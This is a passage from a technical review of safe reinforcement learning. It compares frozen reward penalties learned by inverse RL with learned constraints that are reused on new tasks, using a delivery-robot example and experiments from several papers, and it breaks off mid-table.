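The first line requires the correction to work in the source task. The other two require the forbidden action to gain enough value, relative to the alternatives, to overtake them all. This is the penalty-against-gap condition extended to many steps. The delivery robot makes a single choice, so $Y$ and $Y'$ are both the identity and $D$ is the change in reward. With a penalty of 10, the detour's lead in the source task is $7-0=7$. The short route's reward then rises by 20 and the detour's by 5, a difference of 15. Since 7 is less than 15, the correction fails.

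The term $Y-Y'$ splits into a part due to changed transitions and a part due to the expert's changed policy. In task transfer, the environment stays the same, so the first part is zero. The second part makes the theorem hard to use in advance, because calculating $D$ requires the target expert's policy, and a learner that had this policy would not need to transfer anything. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a correction that does not meet them may still be unsafe.

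With a positive budget, even a learned cost function loses its guarantee. Yue and colleagues give an example with a true cost of 1 for entering a cell and a budget of 0.8 (ignoring a discount that affects both equally). A learned cost of 0.85 rules out the route through that cell. If the floor becomes slippery and the agent reaches the cell only 90% of the time, the route's learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, but its true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it. The cost function still has an advantage over a reward correction, because a change in reward does not change a given policy's cost, although it can change which policy is best.

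### Budgets that no single penalty can express

A positive budget also causes a more basic problem for penalties. Lindner and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that in some CMDPs, every reward IRL could return has at least one unsafe optimal policy. Their proof uses one state, two actions and two costs. Each action incurs a different cost, and each cost has a budget of one half, so the only permitted policy is to choose each action half the time. For this policy to be optimal under an inferred reward, both actions must have the same reward. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, and that exceeds the budget for the first action's cost.

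Proposition 2 is that two tasks can have the same constraints but no single penalty that works in both, even if the learner knows both reward functions. The proof keeps the same two actions and budgets. In one task both actions earn 1, so their penalties must be equal. In the other they earn 0 and 1, so their penalties must differ by 1, which rules out using one penalty function for both tasks.

The same conflict arises if the delivery robot may enter the zone on up to half of all trips. The best permitted policy uses the full allowance in each task, earning an average of 8.5 in the source task and 21 in the target task. As with the allowance of one trip in ten, a penalty makes this policy optimal only if the penalty exactly equals the task's gap.

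| Penalty | Source task (gap 3) | Target task (gap 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any share of trips is optimal | Enters on every trip |
| 10 | Never enters | Enters on every trip |
| 18 | Never enters | Any share of trips is optimal |
| True budget | Enters on half | Enters on half |

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares an agent facing exactly the right penalty to someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random. Every strategy does equally well against that opponent, but a player who always chose rock would lose once the opponent adapted. A constrained solver's multiplier is like an opponent who can adapt, because the solver raises it whenever the agent enters too often, while a frozen penalty stays the same however often the agent enters.

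Neither proposition is an objection to using a penalty for a single hard constraint. *ReLOAD* (2023) defines the "scalarization fallacy" as the belief that adding costs to the reward at their optimal weights solves the constrained problem, but notes an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest possible value. A budget of zero is such a limit. If the gap for every future task is below some known bound, a penalty above that bound keeps the robot out of the zone in all of them.

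### How large is large enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that when the penalty for failure exceeds some finite threshold, every policy that is optimal under the penalty avoids failure and is also the best of the safe policies. The proof assumes predictable dynamics, bounded rewards, and a limit on how long an agent can put off an unavoidable failure. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, but the threshold depends on the reward function.

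The penalty they needed for the same simulated satellite depended on the reward function. In every case, the satellite failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the right point in its orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, they needed a penalty of 111. A third reward function, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, needed at least 136. A penalty of 1 would have been enough for the first reward function, but under the second it left some states where failure was unavoidable with higher values than some safe states.

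Time matters as well, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes long after the decision that caused it. With the satellite's discount factor of 0.6, a penalty ten steps away counts for about 1/165 of its size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a model in which an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps, after which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, comparing the best possible unsafe future with the worst possible safe one shows that it is enough to have

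$$C \;>\; \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=10$, the penalty $C$ has to be above about 1.9. If a new task gives rewards of up to 10 per step, $C$ has to be above about 19. *ROSARL* (2023) points out that a larger environment may also need a larger penalty, since an agent penalized for every step may otherwise prefer a quick failure to a long safe route.

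All these calculations require the rewards of the current task. The demonstrations provide only the source task's gap, so a designer who wants a penalty large enough for future tasks must get an upper bound on those tasks' gaps from somewhere else.

### Why the source task gives no warning

Tests in the source task cannot reveal the problem, because with any penalty above 3 the agent takes the detour, earns a reward of 7 and commits no violations. Any such penalty would also pass a test on new demonstrations of the same task.

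A team that compared the two methods only on the original task could reasonably choose the penalty, because it learns faster and behaves just as well. Yue and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples each kind of learner needs to reach a given accuracy. The bound for the constraint learner is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. The constraint learner needs the extra data to work out which of the actions the expert avoided would have been profitable.

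In the target task, the robot earns 30, while a robot that obeys the rule can earn at most 12, so a team that tracks only reward would see an improvement. When constraint violations became more frequent on a new task in their driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues suspected that a penalty of the wrong size was the cause, but they had the true constraints to check against.

Designers who know the new reward can check whether the robot will enter the zone before it sets out. They can plan the job twice, once with the zone open and once with it closed, and compare the difference in reward with the stored penalty. Here the difference is 18 and the penalty is 10, so the robot will enter. This doesn't establish whether entering is wrong, because a demonstrator who merely disliked the zone, with a strength of 10, would want the robot to take the short route.

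## Experiments that carried learned restrictions to new tasks

In theory, a learned penalty fails on a new task once the reward gap exceeds it, while a learned hard constraint holds however large the gap. Testing this means learning a restriction in one task, reusing it in another and counting the violations. Several teams have done some of this in grid worlds, simulated robots and a driving simulator, but many changed something else along with the reward.

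### Raising the reward at the goal

Yue and colleagues built four seven-by-seven grid worlds. The agent starts in a corner, can move in eight directions, and earns reward only by reaching a goal cell. Entering a forbidden cell has a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.7, so each extra step reduces the goal's value by 30%. In each grid, one learner inferred a reward correction from the expert's behaviour and another inferred a cost function.

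The learned reward corrections and cost functions were then reused in a target version of each grid. The goal's reward rose from 1 in the source grids to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four target grids, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. In the source grids, the learner with the reward correction converged faster. In the target grids, agents using the reward corrections had positive final costs, while agents using the learned cost functions brought the cost down to zero and earned about as much as an expert trained on the true constraints. These results come from three runs with different random seeds.

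The extra randomness makes the result harder to interpret. A random move is equally likely to go in any of eight directions. At a rate of 10%, an agent next to a forbidden cell therefore has a 1.25% chance per step of randomly moving into it, twice the chance in the source grid. Some of the cost in the target grids could therefore come from accidents rather than from a higher reward outweighing the correction.

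A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix changed only the reward. It used the first of the four grids, with a budget of 0.015 instead of zero:

| Goal's reward in the target task | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Learned cost function | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Because the goal is the only source of reward, multiplying its reward by 1.6 has the same effect on the agent's choices as shrinking the correction to about 63% of its size ($1/1.6$). So the correction would still have worked in the source task at 71% of its size, but not at 63%. That is a reasonable safety margin, but doubling the reward exceeds it. The main experiment also doubled the reward in this grid, so the higher reward could have caused the failure there even without the extra randomness. In the other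 three grids the reward rose by a factor of 7 or 15, and a correction would have needed a much larger margin to keep working.

This was an easy test for the learned cost function. Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change which of the permitted policies is best, so an exact solver would return the same policy in all six columns. The goal also stayed in the same place throughout the grid experiments, so they don't show whether a learned constraint would protect an agent whose new task takes it through a part of the grid that didn't matter before.

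Yue and colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged robot called the half-cheetah, which earns reward for the distance it covers but must stay out of a region behind its starting point. In the target task, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added random noise to the robot's observations. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, again over three seeds. The learner with the reward correction reached zero violations sooner in the source task but did not stay safe in the target task, where the constraint learner did better.

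The higher reward is a less convincing explanation here. Multiplying the reward by 1.1 is like shrinking the correction to 91% of its size, which matters only if the correction was barely large enough to begin with. The noise may have had a larger effect, since a robot that misjudges its position can cross a boundary by mistake. The constraint learner performed better under the same noise, but that may be because a constrained solver can adjust its multiplier when violations occur.

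### New goals in the same grid

Lindner and colleagues tested task transfer in ten-by-ten grids by drawing a new set of goals and leaving the rest of the grid unchanged. Each grid has 20 goal cells, each with a reward of about 1, and 10 "limited" cells. Four budgeted constraints, with randomly chosen limits, restrict how often the agent may visit the limited cells. The researchers used 100 random seeds and solved the grids exactly by linear programming, so poorly trained policies can't explain the violations.

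Their own method, CoCoRL, allows only mixtures of the behaviours it has seen demonstrated. They compared it with three ways of using IRL, each of which adds what it has learned, unchanged, to the reward for the new task:

- Average IRL infers a separate reward function from each demonstration and averages them, on the assumption that the rewards specific to each task will cancel out and leave the restriction.
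- Shared Reward IRL splits each inferred reward into a part that belongs to one demonstration and a penalty common to all of them, and learns both at once.
- Known Reward IRL starts with the true reward for each demonstration and learns only the common penalty.

Known Reward IRL is the closest of the three to the frozen penalty in the delivery robot example, and it has information that CoCoRL does not need. Average IRL is a weaker baseline because the goal cells give a reward of about 1 in every demonstration. These rewards don't cancel out, so the agent is still drawn to the old goals in the new task.

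None of the three methods learned safe policies for the new goals, while CoCoRL stayed safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The new reward can't be the whole explanation, because the penalties had also led to many violations with the original goals. There, Known Reward IRL earned a high reward but was unsafe. The other two methods were unsafe with few demonstrations and became safe with more, but then earned less than they could have. This is roughly what the theory predicts for budgeted constraints, which a penalty may be unable to express even in a single task. The grids are therefore better evidence of this limit on penalties than of a new reward outweighing a penalty that used to work.

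Another of their baselines, a useful control, stored the demonstrated policies and picked the highest-scoring one for each new reward. With new goals it was as safe as CoCoRL, because whether a fixed policy breaks the constraints doesn't depend on the reward. It became unsafe when they changed the probability of random moves instead of the goals.

### Driving straight on after learning from turns

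The second test by Lindner and colleagues used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. The learners saw only left and right turns, from drivers with different preferences for speed and steering, and then had to drive straight on. Four constraints applied throughout. They were again budgeted, with generous limits: the car could exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in 20%, be off the road in 10% and be in a collision in 5%.

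The IRL agents earned decent rewards but tended to be unsafe even on the same kinds of trips as in the demonstrations. They violated the constraints substantially more often when they had to go straight on. Since the traffic and the constraints were the same, this increase is better evidence of a transfer problem than the grid results are. CoCoRL remained safe, although it sometimes fell back on a controller that only waits at the junction.

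The pattern of violations also fits the theory. The IRL agents usually avoided crashes, which reduce the reward anyway, but ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars, where the restriction conflicts with the reward. The researchers suspected that the penalty was the wrong size, which is plausible. But cars driving straight through a junction also encounter other cars differently than cars that turn, and this alone could change the number of violations. The researchers could have tested their explanation by changing the penalty's size and measuring the violations again.

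The driving experiment used only five seeds, compared with 100 for the grids. A run of an IRL method took about 20 hours, while most grid experiments finished in under a minute.

### Earlier tests

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues transferred learned constraints between simulated robots. They trained a constraint on a four-legged robot, the Ant, which was rewarded for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go too far in one direction. They then applied the constraint to two other robots. One was the same Ant with two legs disabled, so only the body changed. The other was a simple Point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. That circle runs through the forbidden region, so the new reward conflicted directly with the constraint.

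Over five seeds, agents using the paper's learned constraint matched an expert's performance. Two simpler ways of learning a constraint did worse on the new robots, although one had done equally well on the original tasks. Both led to zero violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though violations ended the episode, apparently because they forbade far too much. This is the reverse of the misreading, and someone who looked only at violations would have thought all three methods equally good.

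For each new robot, the researchers put the learned constraint back into a constrained solver, which found a new multiplier, so the study doesn't show what a frozen penalty would have done.

Glazier and colleagues transferred learned penalties to a new task and let them change there. They learned the penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid, then used them as the starting point for learning in a second grid with a different start, goal and layout, where the learner received another 50 demonstrations. Over 50 random grids, this led to faster learning and better final results than starting from scratch. The new demonstrations let the learner correct any penalty that was the wrong size, which the delivery robot has no chance to do on its new job.

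They scored the results by average reward and by how closely the agent's behaviour resembled the demonstrations. Both measures can hide violations. An agent that behaves like the demonstrators on 98 trips and crosses a forbidden cell on two may still score well on both. Their other experiments, which tested how accurately the method recovers constraints, counted false alarms but not missed constraints, because demonstrations give little information about cells that no sensible route goes near. But when constraints are reused on a new task, missing one is the more dangerous error, as with the second marked zone in the delivery robot's building.

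### Constraints that agents violated anyway

Storing a restriction as a constraint doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it in a new setting. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) studied rules about the order of events, such as "avoid blue areas until you have reached a green one". They tested their method on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. For the new settings, they changed the surroundings rather than the reward function. They enlarged the navigation area, made the surface to be wiped wavy, and tilted the hole by 45 or 90 degrees, compared with at most 10 degrees in training.

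An episode counted as a violation if the agent broke the true rule at any moment. In the new environments, the five other methods violated the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for a reward-learning method on the wiping task, which often got stuck at the start and so had little opportunity to break the rule. Three of the five methods learn constraints, but only on single states and actions. Such constraints can't represent a rule about order, so an agent using them can't be relied on to follow one.

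Cho and colleagues' own method had the lowest violation rates, but it still violated the rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task. Most of these violations were slight. They partly attributed the violations to the solver, whose Lagrangian approximation let the agent trade some violations for reward. For an example constraint from each task, they looked only at episodes in which the agent obeyed the constraint it had learned. The agent broke the true rule in 7.8% of these on average (11.2% on the peg task). So the learned rules were fairly accurate, and many of the violations probably occurred because the solver didn't fully enforce them.

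They also transferred the peg constraint to a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees after four hours of training on each. These were demonstrations, without violation rates or a comparison with a penalty. Peng and Billard (2024) likewise reported neither for a test in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. Their robot arm learned to keep away from four cups and continued to avoid them when the researchers moved its starting points and goals. This test changed little besides the task, but it shows only that a learned constraint can work after such a change. In a related reaching task, the same method found 99.9% of the forbidden points, but only 42% of the points it marked as forbidden were actually forbidden. An arm using such a map would rarely hit anything, but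 it might be unable to reach some new goals that are actually allowed.

Two papers from 2026 focus on how an agent first learns safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use simulated robots to compare their method with other constraint learners that work from fixed datasets. This can show which constraint learner is best, but not how a frozen penalty would compare. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and safety in a single value for each action, and compares the resulting agent with constraint learners on benchmark tasks. It would be interesting to test how well this method transfers, because a value that includes the old task's rewards may be hard to reuse when those rewards change. Yue and colleagues suggest extending transfer research to robotics and large language models.

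### What a clean test would hold fixed

The experiments differ in what changed between the source and target tasks, and in whether an agent had to rely on a frozen penalty:

| Experiment | What changed | Frozen penalty? | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, four grids | Reward and randomness | Yes | Hard |
| Yue and colleagues, one grid | Reward only | Yes | Small budget |
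| Yue and colleagues, half-cheetah | Reward and sensor noise | Yes | Forbidden region |
| Lindner and colleagues, grids | Goals only | Yes | Budgeted |
| Lindner and colleagues, driving | Route only | Yes | Budgeted |
| Anwar and colleagues, Point robot | Reward and body | No | Very small budget |
| Glazier and colleagues | Goal and layout | No, relearned | Finite penalties |
| Cho and colleagues | Surroundings | No | Rules about order |
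| Peng and Billard | Starts and goals | No | Forbidden region |

The one-grid experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a larger reward, but it only multiplied a single reward by a constant. A cleaner test would keep the environment, sensors, demonstrations and true restriction the same while changing the reward in several ways, including moving the goal. The restriction should be a hard constraint rather than a budget, because a penalty may fail to express a budget for reasons unrelated to the new reward.

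Both agents should also use the same learned function, because otherwise the test would compare two learning algorithms as well as two ways of storing a restriction. One agent would subtract the function from the reward, and the other would treat every state or action with a positive value as forbidden. An exact solver would prevent the enforcement problems that Cho and colleagues ran into.

Experimenters should then raise the reward for the short route in small steps, so that they can compare the point of failure with the theory's prediction. If the delivery robot has stored a penalty of 10 and the detour is worth 12, it should start driving through the zone when the reward for the short route passes 22. The robot with the constraint should never do so. If the robot with the penalty switched at 15 or at 40, the difference in reward between the two routes would not fully explain the switch.

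A test that counted only violations of a real prohibition would always favour the constraint. The test therefore also needs a version in which the demonstrator merely has a dislike of strength 10 for the zone but makes the same ten detours in the source task. In the target task, this demonstrator would take the short route, and the robot with the constraint would be wrong to detour.

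## Whether rescaling the penalty for each task removes the danger

The delivery robot's penalty of 10 fails on the new job because nobody changed it when the rewards changed. Hugessen and colleagues argue that such a penalty doesn't have to stay fixed. Their method learns a restriction as a term in the reward, but they say the learned function differs from what a constraint learner would find only by a constant factor. A designer can therefore give it to a constrained solver as a cost function, and the solver will find a multiplier that suits the new task. They conclude that there is "no loss in the transferability of the constraint". Yue and colleagues studied the same approach and concluded that reusing the learned restriction can be unsafe.

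### Two different procedures

The two papers' conclusions can both be true, despite their apparent disagreement, because they concern different uses of the learned function. Yue and colleagues add it to the new reward and look for the best policy without a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues propose solving a constrained problem in which the function is the cost. The theorem about failing corrections covers only the first procedure.

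Neither paper tested the other's procedure. Hugessen and colleagues ran no transfer experiments. Yue and colleagues built their half-cheetah test partly on Hugessen and colleagues' code, but they reused the learned function as a fixed correction. The constraint learner that did better in their tests had learned a different function and applied it through a constrained solver, so the results don't show how the correction would have performed as a constraint.

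Kim and colleagues had already built rescaling into the learning itself. They assume $K$ tasks with known rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$ and an expert for each, and they look for one cost function $c$ that all the tasks share, with a separate multiplier $\lambda^i$ for each task:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi_E^i)-J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi^i)\Big].$$

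The algorithm alternates between solving a constrained problem for each task under the current $c$ and changing $c$ so that its value is as high as possible for the learners' behaviour compared with the experts'. For a new task, it keeps only $c$ and finds a new multiplier.

In a footnote, Kim and colleagues say that the second impossibility result by Lindner and colleagues, that two tasks may have no penalty in common, does not apply to them because they rescale the penalty for each task. If the delivery robot is allowed to enter the zone on half of all trips, no fixed penalty works for both jobs, but a cost of 1 works when it is multiplied by 3 for one job and 18 for the other. They add that plain IRL on the combined data is not enough, so they agree with Yue and colleagues about frozen penalties.

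Rescaling the penalty for each task works for one constraint but not always for several. In Lindner and colleagues' proof, an agent may choose each of two actions at most half the time. Suppose one task gives a higher reward for the first action and another gives a higher reward for the second. To keep the two actions equally attractive, the learner has to penalise the first more in one task and the second more in the other. Multiplying a single cost function by a positive number can't change which action it penalises more, so the learner needs two cost functions, each with its own multiplier.

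Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with walls it could walk through, where each step inside a wall added 1 to its constraint violation. The learned policies matched the experts' rewards and violations on all ten tasks, but the learner had seen demonstrations of all ten. Instead of testing new tasks, they prove that violations will be small on average if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones and there are enough demonstrated tasks. This doesn't rule out large violations on a rare task with an unusually large reward gap. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the method to build control barrier functions, which a controller uses to keep a system inside a safe set of states.

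### Three ways to reuse the same function

Suppose the robot has stored a penalty of 10 for entering the zone. A designer can subtract it from the new reward, give it to a solver that adjusts a multiplier, or remove the zone from the states the robot may enter. In the target task, the robot earns 12 for the detour and 30 for the short route. The table also includes a later job in which it earns 60 for the short route.

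| Use of the stored function | Short route earns 30 | Short route earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen penalty of 10 | Enters (20 against 12) | Enters (50 against 12) |
| Multiplier of 2, kept from the first job | Detour (10 against 12) | Enters (40 against 12) |
| New multiplier for each job | Detour | Detour |
| Zone removed | Detour | Detour |

The second row shows that rescaling once is not enough. A multiplier of 2 makes the penalty 20, which is above the first job's gap of 18, but if the designer then keeps the penalty frozen at 20, it is below the later job's gap of 48.

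Kim and colleagues' solver starts with a multiplier of zero. It finds the best policy for that multiplier, measures the policy's cost, raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess over the budget, and repeats. If each round of violations adds 1 to the robot's penalty, the robot chooses the short route for the first 18 rounds, as the penalty rises from 0 to 17. The routes tie at 18, and above that the robot takes the detour. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the real building the robot would drive through the zone in all 18 rounds.

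The same solver returns an even mixture of all the policies it found. After 1,000 rounds, the robot would still enter the zone on about 1.8% of trips. Using only the last policy would fix this for a hard constraint, but with a positive budget, the mixing is what produces the permitted share of entries.

Kim and colleagues also warn that simple solvers of this kind can oscillate and violate the constraint during training. In their own experiments they used a version that damps the oscillations.

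Removing the zone avoids the search for a multiplier, and the new reward no longer matters. But the designer has to decide which stored values count as forbidden, because a neural network may output small positive numbers almost everywhere. And if the floor is slippery, deleting the zone from the map won't stop the robot from sliding in. The designer would have to remove every action that might end in the zone.

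### What the designer has to supply

A solver raises the multiplier because someone has specified that the function is a constraint. If the demonstrator merely disliked the zone, rescaling would turn that dislike into a prohibition. Someone must therefore establish whether the demonstrator was obeying a rule before rescaling can correct the size of the penalty.

The solver also needs a budget. For a single task, Kim and colleagues set it to the expert's own cost. They write that it is unclear how to set one for a task nobody has demonstrated, and they assume that a budget of zero is right and that some policy can meet it. The second assumption can easily fail when a neural network computes the cost. Suppose the network mistakenly assigns the detour a cost of 0.01. Every delivery then exceeds a budget of zero, so the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 1,200 the robot does better by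 standing still. A budget of 0.05 would get the robot moving again, but would also let it enter the zone on about one trip in 250.

The solver has to estimate the policy's cost in the target task, which takes a good model or real trips. It measures that cost with the stored cost function, so it can't detect a violation that the function misses. If the learner assigned no cost to the building's second marked zone, the penalty for entering that zone stays at zero however much it is rescaled.

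The sign of the learned function also matters. A learner could explain the ten detours by adding a bonus of 4 to the detour instead of a penalty to the zone, which would make the detour worth 11 and the route through the zone worth 10. As a cost function, this bonus gives the detour a cost of −4 and the zone a cost of 0. Both routes meet a budget of zero, so the multiplier never rises and the robot drives through the zone. Hugessen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the learned function positive, or nearly so, and pushing it towards zero on the expert's own trajectories. Kim and colleagues let costs range from −1 to 1, so an agent could in principle offset a violation by spending time in states with negative cost.

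### Preferences mixed into the function

Rescaling also inflates any ordinary preferences in the learned function. Suppose the demonstrator is forbidden to enter the zone and also has a slight dislike, of strength 1, for driving on carpet. The demonstrator never drove on carpet in the source task because a tiled corridor was just as quick. The learner stores a penalty of 10 for the zone and 1 for the carpet. In the target task, the route through the zone earns 30, a carpeted detour earns 12 and a tiled detour earns 5.

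The demonstrator would take the carpeted detour. With a frozen penalty, the robot enters the zone because 20 is greater than 11. A multiplier between 2 and 7 would give the right result, but a solver with a budget of zero keeps raising the multiplier because the carpet still has a positive penalty. Eventually the robot takes the tiled detour, giving up 7 units of reward to avoid something the demonstrator would have accepted for 1.

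A budget of 1 would allow the carpet on every trip and lead to the right route here. But to choose that budget, the designer would need to know which part of the function is a rule and which part is a preference. These methods assume the reward is known and complete, so any preference missing from it may end up in the function.

### Very large penalties

A simpler fix is to use one very large penalty for every job. This works if the robot only ever enters the zone by deliberate choice and someone can bound the reward gaps of all future jobs. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty exists under such conditions. In the table, a penalty of 1,000,000 would keep the robot out of the zone on both jobs.

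It works less well when entering the zone is only a risk. Imagine a corridor beside the zone where the robot has a 1% chance of sliding in. With a penalty of 10, that risk costs the robot 0.1 on average, so it will use the corridor for any gain above 0.1. In general, deterring a risk of probability $p$ that brings a gain of $g$ takes

$$w \;\ge\; \frac{g}{p} .$$

If the corridor earns 5 more than the detour, the penalty has to be at least 500. If the chance of sliding is one in 10,000, the penalty has to be at least 50,000. So the designer needs to know the smallest risk that matters as well as the largest gain. The penalty formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each action leads to one definite next state.

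Raising the penalty further causes the opposite problem. Suppose even the detour carries a risk of one in 10,000. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the expected penalty is 100, while the reward for the delivery is only 12, so the robot stays where it is. A strictly hard constraint has the same effect, since every delivery route carries some risk. *ROSARL* defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so some policy still counts as safe when every route is risky. But under this definition, a robot that can reduce its risk by never leaving its charging station would have to stay there.

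A budget lets the designer state how much risk is acceptable. If the robot may enter the zone once in 1,000 trips, it can use the detour freely and the risky corridor on about one trip in eleven. To get the same result with a penalty, the designer would have to set the penalty to exactly the value at which the two routes score equally, and then choose the right mixture of them.

Making the penalty enormous is also difficult in practice. Hugessen and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the learned function because unbounded rewards can make training diverge, and the basic version of their method clips the function to a fixed range. The designer would therefore probably have to add the enormous penalty after learning.

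### Positive budgets weaken the guarantee

In Yue and colleagues' slippery-floor example, a learned cost function lost its guarantee because the budget was positive. Discounting can also break the guarantee, even when the environment stays the same. In the small grid where they changed only the reward, the discount factor was 0.7 and the budget was 0.015. Entering a forbidden cell with a cost of 1 after twelve steps adds $0.7^{12}\approx 0.014$ to the discounted cost, so an agent that waits that long can enter once and stay within the budget.

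Another reason is that the demonstrations may not determine the size of the cost. For positive budgets, Yue and colleagues assume an expert who never randomises. Suppose entering the zone has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5. An expert who has to use the same route every time takes the detour, and any learned cost above 0.5 explains that choice. Now suppose the learner settles on 0.6, and the robot gets a new job in the same building, where only the reward and the solver differ. If the new solver may randomise, the robot can enter on 83% of trips, when the true limit is 50%.

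Yue and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again under two further conditions: the environment stays the same, and the expert's best policy in the source task is also the best in the target task. The second condition rules out most new destinations. Even without the guarantee, they prefer the cost function to a reward correction, because a new reward affects the cost function less.

### Why learning a penalty remains attractive

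Penalties are easier to learn, and the benchmark results are good. Hugessen and colleagues used five simulated robots that mostly had to stay out of part of their track. They compared their method with a standard constraint learner over five random seeds, measuring how often an episode contained a violation and how much reward the agent earned before the first one. Even the basic version had a significantly lower violation rate on nearly every summary statistic. The improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four statistics. For each robot, they tuned only the learning rate of the cost function.

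They caution that results varied a lot between seeds and that the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could explain part of the difference. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations contained violations, both methods kept violations near zero, and the new method earned significantly more reward only at 20%. All of these tests used the task the demonstrations came from, where a penalty of the right size is enough.

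The theory also favours penalties for learning. Yue and colleagues' bounds on the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$, leaving out logarithmic terms, are

$$\text{correction: } \frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{constraint: } \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Besides the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the constraint learner's bound contains $\sigma$, which grows as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. The closest calls are the hardest to classify as profitable or not. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a constraint learner must need more data.

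Learning a correction from less data may also cause problems later if the designer turns the correction into a constraint. By Yue and colleagues' definition, a valid correction may penalise any action the expert didn't take, including harmless ones. Suppose the source task had a third route, outside the zone, that earned only 5. A correction could subtract 2 for using it and still explain every demonstration. As a frozen penalty, the 2 would matter only when the choice between routes was close. As a cost with a budget of zero, it would close the route entirely. A valid cost function for a hard constraint can't penalise that route, because taking it would not have earned the expert more. Hugessen and colleagues' claim that the two functions differ only in scale therefore doesn't hold for every correction that fits the demonstrations. The constraint learner needs part of its extra data to distinguish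 harmless routes like this one from forbidden ones.

SafeQIL, a 2026 method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones instead of learning a separate restriction. As the resemblance falls, it gives less weight to the task reward and more to a safety penalty. It also tries to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states below that of the nearest demonstrated state. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained and tested it on the same four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each, and did not test transfer to new tasks or list it among their plans. Even on the training tasks, its average safety cost was between 29 and 70, compared with 49 to 392 for an agent without constraints and zero for the human demonstrators.

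The delivery robot example suggests that the two safeguards would transfer differently. The safety penalty is the logarithm of the estimated resemblance, so a state with a resemblance of 1% has a penalty of about 4.6. That penalty is fixed, so a larger reward on the far side of the zone could outweigh it. The cap on values might work better if the designer recalculated it with the new rewards, because it would rise and fall with the value of the permitted route. But the recorded trips all lead to the old destination, so the nearest demonstrated state may not accurately show what the permitted route is worth on the new job.

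## Joint beliefs about the reward and the constraint

Turning a learned penalty into a constraint is right only if the demonstrator was obeying a rule. Ten detours aren't enough to establish that, but a learner can assign a probability to each explanation instead of picking one. Each explanation combines a reward function with a set of constraints, so these probabilities form a joint posterior over both.

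### Bayes' rule for combinations

Let $r$ be a reward function and $C$ a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner gives each combination a prior probability $P(r,C)$. After the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r,C\mid\mathcal{D}) \;=\; \frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid r,C)\,P(r,C)}{\sum_{r',C'}P(\mathcal{D}\mid r',C')\,P(r',C')} .$$

The likelihood $P(\mathcal{D}\mid r,C)$ is the maximum-entropy likelihood restricted to trajectories that avoid $C$. A preference changes $r$ and a prohibition changes $C$, so the posterior assigns them separate probabilities even when they lead to almost the same behaviour.

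The calculation takes a lot of computation for all but small problems, because the likelihood contains a sum over all allowed trajectories and the learner has to recompute it for every combination of reward and constraint. The six-by-six grid that Shah and colleagues used has 36 cells and therefore about 69 billion possible sets of forbidden cells, and the learner would have to pair each set with every candidate reward.

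### Why the beliefs have to be joint

A learner could save effort by estimating the reward and the constraint separately, but it would lose the link between them. Suppose it considers whether a rule forbids the marked zone and whether the demonstrator dislikes the zone with a strength of 10. It starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations. With $\beta=1$, ten detours change these to:

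| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No dislike | Almost 0 | 0.33 |
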